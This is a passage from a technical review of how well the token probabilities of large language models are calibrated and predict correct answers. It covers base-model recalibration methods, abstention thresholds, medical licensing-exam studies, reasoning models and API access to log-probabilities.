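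Luo and colleagues also state that a single disagreement pushes the temperature up without limit whenever the base model gives the chat model's choice a probability below $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of options. This is true for two options but not always for more. For example, if the chat model's logits are 5, 4, 0 and 0 and the base model's probabilities are 0.2, 0.8, 0 and 0, the best temperature is about 2. The proposition still describes a real tendency. When Luo and colleagues fitted a temperature only to one Yi chat model's disagreements, it kept rising throughout training.

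Their method, disagreement-aware confidence alignment (DACA), therefore drops the disagreements and minimises

$$\sum_{i\,:\,\hat y_{\text{base}}(x_i)=\hat y_{\text{chat}}(x_i)}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,P_{\text{chat},T}(\cdot\mid x_i)\bigr)$$

where $\hat y$ is the option each model chooses. The fit requires no labels. The table gives the ECE on MMLU, averaged over its 57 subjects, and on MedMCQA, a set of medical multiple-choice questions.

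| Chat model | Questions | Uncorrected | DACA | Temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | MMLU | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MMLU | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | MMLU | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama 3 70B | MMLU | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3 70B | MedMCQA | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MedMCQA | 0.218 | 0.039 | 0.041 |

DACA does about as well as a temperature fitted to labelled answers. Its small advantage in three of the MMLU rows is weak evidence that it is better, because the labelled fits used a separate and very small set of questions for each subject. Much of the ECE that remains on MMLU could also be due to chance. A subject has about 250 test questions on average, so even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.05 or more.

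A base model that is calibrated across all questions may not be calibrated on the questions where a chat model agrees with it, because agreement between the two models makes the answer more likely to be right. The base model's confidence on these questions is somewhat too low. This underconfidence may help DACA by offsetting the lower accuracy on the questions DACA leaves out, where the models disagree.

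The reference can be a base model other than the chat model's own. OpenAI has not released a base version of GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues used three small open base models instead. On MedMCQA, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.080 with Llama 3 8B, 0.078 with Qwen2.5 7B and 0.070 with Gemma 3 12B, with better calibrated reference models producing larger drops.

### Evidence from successive training stages

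The most informative of these tests for the effect of post-training used the public Tulu 3 checkpoints, which start from Llama 3.1 8B. Luo and colleagues recalibrated the model after each stage and tested it on MedMCQA.

| Stage | ECE before / after DACA | Brier score before / after DACA |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.149 / 0.046 | 0.237 / 0.213 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.251 / 0.054 | 0.282 / 0.212 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 0.252 / 0.060 | 0.282 / 0.212 |

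Before correction, DPO added 0.10 to the ECE and RLVR added almost nothing. After correction, all three versions have nearly equal Brier scores. Once most of the calibration error is gone, the Brier score depends mainly on accuracy and on how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Preference training therefore seems to have inflated this model's confidence without making its probabilities less informative, unless a rise in accuracy offset a loss of separation.

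This comes closest to testing whether preference training preserves the ranking, but it covers only one pipeline. It also starts from the SFT version, so it cannot show whether SFT had already removed information that the base model had.

### Using the layers inside the model

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, examined the disagreements between base and chat models that DACA discards. They applied each model's output layer to its hidden state at every layer to get the option probabilities at that point. The two models' probabilities stayed similar through most of the network on questions where the models agree, but diverged sharply at some intermediate layer on questions where they disagree.

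Their method, Dual-Align, combines two losses for each question $x$:

$$\mathcal L(T;x)=(1-w_x)\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(P_{\text{base}}\,\|\,P_{\text{chat},T}\bigr)+w_x\bigl(S_{\text{chat}}(x,T)-S_{\text{base}}(x)\bigr)^2$$

The weight $w_x$ is the size of the largest layer-to-layer jump in the difference between the two models. For a question with a sharp split, the method therefore relies less on the base model's answer probabilities and more on $S$. To calculate $S$, it takes the logit of the predicted token at each layer from the split onwards, applies a softmax to these logits, and computes the entropy of the result.

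A low $S$ means that the logit is much larger at some layers than at others. The 2026 paper interprets it as a sign that the chat model settles on an answer early and keeps the same high confidence, but by the formula, equal logits at every layer would give the highest possible entropy. Dividing by $T$ shrinks the differences between layers, so matching the base model's $S$ may be another way to estimate how much post-training inflated the logits.

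The practical results are better than the explanation. The table gives the ECE on MMLU.

| Chat model | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature from labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.078 | 0.029 | 0.015 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.167 | 0.051 | 0.024 | 0.023 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.238 | 0.168 | 0.052 | 0.052 |

Each method produces one temperature per model, so the columns differ only in how well that temperature calibrates the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, using the KL term alone on all questions gave an ECE of 0.103, hardly better than no correction. This supports the earlier finding that disagreements distort a direct fit to the base model.

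The gains were much smaller in two other Qwen2.5 models. In the 7B version, Dual-Align reached an ECE of 0.094, compared with 0.103 for DACA. In the 32B version, Dual-Align lowered ECE only from 0.113 to 0.092. The same comparison lists an uncorrected ECE of 0.238 for Qwen2.5 14B, which is probably a copying error because Gemma has the same value in the main results.

### When the ranking is weak

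Temperature scaling can correct a model's overall confidence even when the MSP poorly predicts which individual answers are correct. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) gives an example outside the usual exam format. A person describes a puzzle piece, and GPT-4.1 has to find it among 24 similar pieces and place it on a board. The confidence score comes from the probabilities of the piece numbers at the token where the model names its choice.

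GPT-4.1 chose the right piece in 53% of 554 placements, but its mean confidence was 97%. Poelitz and colleagues fitted a temperature to labelled placements from a separate set and got 16.5, so a logit gap of 16.5 now counts as much as a gap of 1 did before.

| Score | Mean confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.973 | 0.442 | 0.439 | 64.4% |
| Temperature of 16.5 | 0.531 | 0.157 | 0.271 | 62.3% |

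The correction removed the average overconfidence and almost two thirds of the ECE, but the AUROC stayed in the range that Hendrycks and Gimpel called poor. The corrected score is also not a good probability estimate. Its Brier score of 0.271 is worse than the 0.249 that would result from assuming a 53% chance for every placement.

The AUROC moved slightly because changing the temperature can reorder questions with more than two options. The API also returned only the 20 most likely tokens, so the researchers had to assign a fixed low score to any missing token. The difference of two percentage points was not statistically significant.

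Acting on a weak score may lead people to reject correct answers. Poelitz and colleagues also prompted GPT-4.1 separately to estimate how likely each piece was, and added a note of doubt to its message whenever the likelihoods it gave were widely spread. This measure had an AUROC of about 55% for detecting errors. People who read the messages with these notes accepted 60% of correct placements and 50% of wrong ones, compared with 79% and 57% among people who read the same messages without the notes. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the pattern is what one would expect when many warnings fall on correct answers.

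### The threshold for abstaining

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $c$ points. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right, giving it has an expected score of $q-c(1-q)$, which is positive only if

$$q>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 1/2 for a penalty of 1 and 2/3 for a penalty of 2. This is Chow's rule again, so it needs a calibrated MSP.

The rule fails with an overconfident chat model. At a penalty of 2, the threshold is 2/3, so an answer with an MSP of 0.95 passes. If that answer has only a 60% chance of being right, the model should have declined the question. The user can either recalibrate the MSP or learn a threshold for the raw MSP from labelled questions.

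For two-option questions, recalibrating the MSP has the same effect on which answers are accepted as raising the threshold on the raw MSP. If the fitted temperature is 2, a threshold of 0.90 on the corrected MSP accepts the same answers as a threshold of 0.988 on the raw one. In the DACA study, accuracy among the accepted MedMCQA answers was higher after recalibration at every fixed threshold from 0.55 to 0.95. Recalibration lowers the MSPs, so fewer answers pass each threshold, and those that do are more likely to be correct. Accuracy at a fixed threshold can therefore rise even if the ranking of answers does not improve.

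### Abstention with twenty labelled questions

Plaut and colleagues tested the learned threshold on their fifteen chat models. They drew 20 labelled questions at random, chose the threshold that scored best on them for each model, and applied it to the remaining questions. The scores below are points per 100 questions, first without abstention and then with a threshold on the MSP.

| Model | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 2 | Declined at a penalty of 2 |
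|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −19.4 / −11.1 | −79.0 / −1.5 | 98.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.6 / 29.6 | −11.5 / 18.0 | 58.2% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 34.2 / 34.2 | 1.3 / 4.7 | 5.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.0 / 38.0 | 2.5 / 27.9 | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.6 / 62.8 | 42.5 / 52.0 | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o | 73.2 / 73.5 | 59.9 / 61.4 | 2.2% |

The largest score gains are the weakest evidence that maximum softmax probability predicts correct answers. Llama 2 7B gained 77 points at a penalty of 2 by declining almost every question, and a model that declined every question would score zero without any useful measure of confidence. Scores well above zero are better evidence. Llama 3.1 8B rose from −11.5 to 18.0, which required a threshold that kept mostly correct answers.

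GPT-3.5 Turbo gained by declining 46 of every 100 questions. Its scores imply that about 24 of those answers would have been wrong, which is about half, compared with a third of its answers overall. Accuracy rose from 67.5% on all questions to about 84% on the ones it still answered, but the model also withheld about 22 correct answers per 100 questions.

SOLAR's results show why the ranking matters. SOLAR starts from nearly the same score as GPT-3.5 Turbo but has a much lower AUROC, and abstention raised its score by only 3.4 points, compared with 25.4 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A better threshold would not have closed the gap. When Plaut and colleagues used half of the questions to set the threshold, SOLAR reached 8.4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo reached 28.4.

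GPT-4o gained little despite having the highest AUROC of the fifteen models. Plaut and colleagues expected this, because a model that is usually right is more likely to decline a right answer by accident. The small sample also limited its gain, since twenty questions contain fewer than three GPT-4o errors on average, which is very few for setting a threshold. With half of the questions, its score at a penalty of 2 rose from 60.1 to 66.1. With only ten questions it reached 65.8, more than with twenty, so the result can depend on which questions are drawn.

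Abstention sometimes lowered the score. The paper's text names one case, Llama 3.1 8B with a threshold on the Max Logit, but its table contains three, all with the Max Logit:

| Model | Penalty | Without abstention | With a Max Logit threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 25.6 | 25.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | 38.1 | 34.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2 | 42.5 | 41.1 |

All three losses disappear when half of the questions are used to set the threshold, so they probably arose because the twenty labelled questions were unrepresentative. The MSP never lowered a model's average score over the five question sets, but it lowered scores on individual sets. On ARC-Challenge with a penalty of 1, for example, Mistral 7B scored 41.3 without abstention and 35.4 with an MSP threshold.

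## Tests on medical examinations and on newer models

Plaut and colleagues tested chat models on general question sets, so their results might not hold in a specialist field. Medicine is a useful field to test because licensing examinations provide thousands of multiple-choice questions, and a doctor using a model needs to know which answers to verify.

### Answer letters on licensing questions

In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They ended each prompt with an opening bracket and added 25 to the logit of every option letter, which made any other reply very unlikely. Adding the same amount to every letter's logit leaves the letters' relative probabilities unchanged, so the top probability is almost the same as an MSP renormalised over the letters.

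When GPT-4 gave an answer a probability of about 0.96, the answer was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. It scored between 49% and 59% on the study's official practice questions, so a probability that high seems to have hardly helped predict whether its answer was right. These figures describe calibration at one level of confidence and do not give an AUROC.

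Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) measured AUROC in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*. They gave nine chat models about 2,500 questions from MedQA, which is based on the United States medical licensing examination. Each model had to complete a fixed sentence with its answer letter, then a second sentence with its confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers compared this stated confidence with the probability the model assigned to the letter, calculated over the whole vocabulary.

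| Model | AUROC, stated confidence (%) | AUROC, letter probability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 51 | 71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60 | 74 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 56 | 76 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 57 | 76 |
| GPT-4 | 61 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 58 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 70 | 87 |

The letter probability was the better predictor in every model. On Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale, its AUROC was good in three models and fair in the other six. Plaut and colleagues also tested four of these models, and their average AUROCs on general questions are within about 6 points of these values. AUROC again rose with accuracy.

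The results were weaker in Chinese. On questions from mainland China's licensing examination, the AUROC of the letter probability fell to 56% for Phi-3-Mini and 59% for Llama 3.1 8B. Bentegeac and colleagues suspect that these small models saw little Chinese text in training.

Stated confidence ranks answers poorly partly because the models used so few values. They usually gave multiples of 5 and rarely went below 80. GPT-3.5 Turbo stated a confidence above 98 for 95% of its right answers and 91% of its wrong ones. If a score can only say "high" or "low", its AUROC is

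$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1+h_R-h_W}{2}$$

where $h_R$ and $h_W$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that score high. For GPT-3.5 Turbo this gives 52%, the same as the measured value, so its stated numbers contained almost no information beyond that one division.

The models were also overconfident. Gemma 2 9B had the worst Brier score for letter probabilities, 0.35, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 0.5 to every answer. Its AUROC was 74%, so its probabilities had some value for ranking answers even though they were poor estimates of correctness.

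For GPT-4o, the Brier scores of the two confidence measures are almost equal (0.09 for the letter probability and 0.10 for stated confidence), although the AUROCs differ by 17 points. GPT-4o was right on 89% of the questions, and a constant forecast of 89% would also score 0.10. When a model makes few errors, the Brier score depends mostly on its accuracy and is a poor measure of how well its confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

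### Choosing which answers to check

Bentegeac and colleagues also looked for the letter-probability threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-4o, 79% of right answers and 13% of wrong answers were above it. For every 1,000 questions, a doctor who checked only the answers below the threshold would review about 280 and find 96 of the 110 errors. About two thirds of the reviewed answers would be right.

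The best threshold for GPT-4o rounds to 100%, as it does for GPT-4 and both Gemma models, so rounding probabilities to whole percentages would hide the differences this filter depends on. The researchers chose each threshold on the same questions they used to evaluate it, so results on new questions would probably be slightly worse.

Two other checks support using the answer letter's probability alone. The entropy of the distribution over the answer letters worked about as well. Perplexity, which combines the probabilities of all the tokens in the reply, worked less well, with an AUROC of 77% for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 84% for the letter's probability. Most tokens in these replies belonged to the fixed sentences, so their probabilities had little to do with medicine.

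### Newer models on rheumatology questions

In October 2026, Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues ran a similar test on much newer models (*Decision and System One Models in Rheumatology*, 2026). They used 172 questions from Spain's examination for specialist medical training, in Spanish and in English, and published and hospital case descriptions, each with 5 to 18 candidate diagnoses. The right diagnosis was among the candidates in 52 of these cases.

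Most of the models are decision models, a new class of model that receives a case and a list of allowed answers and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. The study included TypeSafe AI's Jev, Cloudflare's Clef, Microsoft-Decision-1, Convai Innovations' Laya, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, accessed through the Decisions API. The three ordinary language models (GPT-6 Sol, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B) had to write a probability for each answer.

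The table gives the number of errors and the AUROC on the examination, first in Spanish and then in English, and the AUROC on the 52 cases.

| Model | Probability | Exam errors | AUROC, exam (%) | AUROC, cases (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | Returned | 12 / 14 | 90.4 / 91.6 | 73.7 |
| Clef | Returned | 14 / 12 | 85.1 / 78.9 | 80.0 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | Returned | 21 / 24 | 83.1 / 93.3 | 81.1 |
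| Laya | Returned | 134 / 129 | 61.3 / 52.2 | 32.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Returned | 4 / 4 | – | 87.6 |
| GPT-6 Sol, reasoning | Stated | 1 / 1 | – | 87.2 |
| GPT-6 Sol, no reasoning | Stated | 1 / 1 | – | 78.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | Stated | 33 / 30 | 61.0 / 58.7 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Stated | 62 / 55 | 57.4 / 60.5 | 57.0 |

These multiple-choice results are not tests of the MSP. Madrid-García and colleagues do not describe any of the returned probabilities as the probability of an answer token, and the developers of Jev and GPT-6 Luna have not disclosed how their models work. Clef is the most similar to the models in earlier studies, because Cloudflare fine-tuned it from a Qwen language model.

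These results again show that a model's probabilities can be poorly calibrated and still predict which answers are correct. On the 52 cases, Microsoft-Decision-1 had a mean probability of 0.73 and an accuracy of 40%, but an AUROC of 81%. Jev was well calibrated on the examination, with an ECE of 0.03 in Spanish and 0.01 in English, but its ECE on the cases was 0.17. A user who had checked Jev's calibration only on examination questions would have trusted its diagnoses too much.

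According to Madrid-García and colleagues, an earlier benchmark, *Jev in Medicine* (2026), found Jev better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol, but this did not let users accept more answers at a given level of accuracy. *General Decision Models* (2026) tested another family of decision models, called kev, on 200 medical questions. The largest kev model was more accurate than the smallest (76.0% compared with 33.5%) but less well calibrated (an ECE of 0.145 compared with 0.066).

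GPT-6 Sol's stated probabilities separated right diagnoses from wrong ones about as well as GPT-6 Luna's returned probabilities did. That is much better than the 70% for GPT-4o's stated confidence in 2024, but the two studies used different questions and prompts. Stated probabilities from the two small open models were still close to useless.

A high option probability is also misleading when the right option is not on the list. In another 18 cases, no candidate was the right diagnosis, so every answer was wrong. A threshold of 0.90 would still have accepted at least one of these answers in six of the nine model settings. When the researchers added "None of the above" as an option, GPT-6 Sol never chose it in these cases. Kadavath and colleagues found a similar weakness in base models in 2022.

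### Too few errors to measure

The table has no examination AUROC for GPT-6 Luna or GPT-6 Sol because Madrid-García and colleagues required at least five right and five wrong answers. The reason for such a rule is clear if the AUROC is written as an average over the wrong answers:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_W}\sum_{j=1}^{n_W} g_j$$

Here $g_j$ is the share of right answers that score higher than wrong answer $j$, with ties counting half. GPT-6 Luna made four errors in each language, so each error would determine a quarter of the AUROC. If 90% of the right answers scored higher than each wrong answer, the AUROC would be 90%. If one error instead scored higher than 90% of the right answers, the AUROC would fall to 70%. With so few errors, the AUROC is imprecise despite the 168 right answers.

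If the values of $g_j$ have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the AUROC is about 10 percentage points with four errors and 2 points with a hundred. Collecting a hundred errors would take 4,300 questions at GPT-6 Luna's error rate and 17,200 at GPT-6 Sol's.

Mistakes in the answer key also matter more when a model is almost always right. GPT-6 Sol's only error was on a question from 2011–2012 about the most effective way to prevent hip fractures. The official answer is physical activity, but GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Jev and Microsoft-Decision-1 all chose bisphosphonates, a class of drugs that strengthen bone. Madrid-García and colleagues note that the key may no longer match current practice.

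If the answer key marks a model's right answer wrong, that answer's probability will resemble those of the model's other right answers, so its $g_j$ will be about 0.5 on average. If one of four recorded errors were such an answer, an AUROC of 90% would fall to 80%. The mistake in the key would also make the model look overconfident when it was not.

Models make more errors on harder questions. GPT-6 Luna got 19 of the 52 cases wrong and GPT-6 Sol got 12 wrong with reasoning, which were enough errors to calculate an AUROC. The 95% confidence intervals are still about 20 percentage points wide, from 77% to 96% for GPT-6 Luna and from 75% to 96% for GPT-6 Sol. An AUROC from hard questions also may not apply to easy ones. For example, Jev's AUROC was about 91% on the examination and 74% on the cases.

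When the strongest models make almost no errors on an examination, the data can show that few confident answers are wrong, but not how well probability identifies the remaining errors. This limits any test of whether correctness prediction keeps improving with accuracy, as it did across the fifteen chat models.

### When the model reasons first

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, which changes what the probability of the final letter means. Write $r$ for the reasoning and $k$ for an option. The chance that the model ends up choosing $k$ is

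$$P(k\mid x)=\sum_r P(r\mid x)\,P(k\mid x,r)$$

The probability at the answer token is $P(k\mid x,r)$, which is conditional on the one piece of reasoning that the model wrote. Suppose a model's reasoning leads to B in 60% of attempts and to C in 40%, and the model then gives whichever letter it reached a probability of 0.99. If B is right, the model is right 60% of the time, but its MSP is 0.99 in every attempt. Only repeated sampling would reveal its uncertainty. This is also why the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues predicts calibration problems in step-by-step answers.

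Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, measured how well token probabilities indicate whether such answers are correct. They sampled many responses to each question from five open reasoning models (two Qwen3 models, two Gemma 4 models and GPT-OSS-20B). The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice set of graduate-level science questions, and from two years of AIME, a mathematics competition with numerical answers.

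They distinguished two uses of a confidence score. It can identify questions that a model is likely to answer correctly, or it can pick out the right answers among several responses to one question. In their example, a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets nine right on the first question, where every response has a confidence score of 1, and one right on the second, where every response has a score of 0. The AUROC is 90% over all twenty responses but 50% within each question, because all ten responses to a question have the same score.

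The table gives the results on GPQA-Diamond, averaged over the five models. Each value is the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong response, in which the right response scored higher. The researchers averaged each score over all the tokens in a response.

| Score | Same question (%) | Different questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of the top probability | 53.2 | 66.5 |
| Negative entropy | 53.4 | 66.8 |
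| Self-certainty | 56.5 | 70.8 |
| Logit gap | 56.5 | 71.2 |

Self-certainty is the average negative log-probability of the 20 most likely tokens. It rises when one token is much more probable than the others. The logit gap is the difference between the highest logit and the twentieth highest.

The column for different questions is more comparable to the AUROCs from ordinary multiple-choice tests, where each model answers each question once. The column for the same question is relevant to choosing the best of several sampled answers, where the average top probability was only slightly better than chance.

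The logit gap works better for comparing different questions than for comparing responses to the same question, partly because a model always gets some questions right and others wrong. Zhou and colleagues also compared each question's average score with its share of right responses. Across all three sets, the logit gap ordered 74% of question pairs correctly. This fell to 67% when they kept only questions with both right and wrong responses. The AUROC within questions was 62%, and the difference between 67% and 62% was not statistically clear.

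A score averaged over a whole response is also quite different from the MSP at the answer letter. The geometric mean of the top probability was about 0.98 for tokens that contained digits and 0.77 for tokens that contained ordinary words, so a response with more calculation may score higher without being more likely to be correct.

The measure closest to the MSP is Zhou and colleagues' logit gap averaged over only the tokens of the final answer, which had an AUROC of 63% within questions. In most of the models, this was better than scoring the reasoning, but it is still poor on Hendrycks and Gimpel's scale. The figure combines multiple-choice letters with numerical answers, so the AUROC for letters alone may differ. For ranking different questions, a score from the reasoning or from the whole written reply after it worked better in every model.

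The first 1,000 tokens of a response were enough to rank questions almost as well as longer stretches did, but they gave almost no information about which responses to the same question were right. That information was concentrated near the end of the response. Zhou and colleagues used the early tokens to decide how many responses to sample and the last 500 tokens to weight the votes. This method reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a majority vote over 256 responses, and used 18% as much compute.

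Zenn and Geiping, in *When are likely answers right?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, studied the probability of a whole output instead. They found that more probable outputs were often more correct, but this depended on the task, the model and the decoding method (the procedure for choosing tokens). Beam search, which looks for the single most probable output, often produced outputs that were more probable but less likely to be correct.

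This does not apply to one-letter answers, because greedy decoding already picks the most likely letter. Searching for a more likely output can change the result only when the answer has multiple tokens.

### Access to token probabilities

Bentegeac and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini in 2024 because neither provided token probabilities through its API. Much of the evidence on newer models comes from users' reports on developer forums, which are less reliable than official documentation and can quickly become outdated.

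OpenAI appears to restrict access to token probabilities when a model reasons. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes a GPT-5 series error message that reads "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." According to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, this restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user reports that both models returned token probabilities when reasoning was off, but not when the user also required a fixed output structure. GPT-4.1 nano, which does not reason, returned them too, according to *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*.

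A user in *Get logprobs at output token level* tried Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and received an error message that the current model did not support log-probabilities. The user reported the same problem with almost every other model they tried. The *MORABLES* finding on Claude 3.5 does not establish whether Anthropic's newer models offer log-probabilities.

Researchers can still read every probability in open models, as Zhou and colleagues did. With a closed reasoning model, they can prompt it to state a probability, or sample many answers and count how often each option appears. OpenAI's Decisions API returns a probability for each option, but users cannot tell whether it comes from a softmax over answer tokens.
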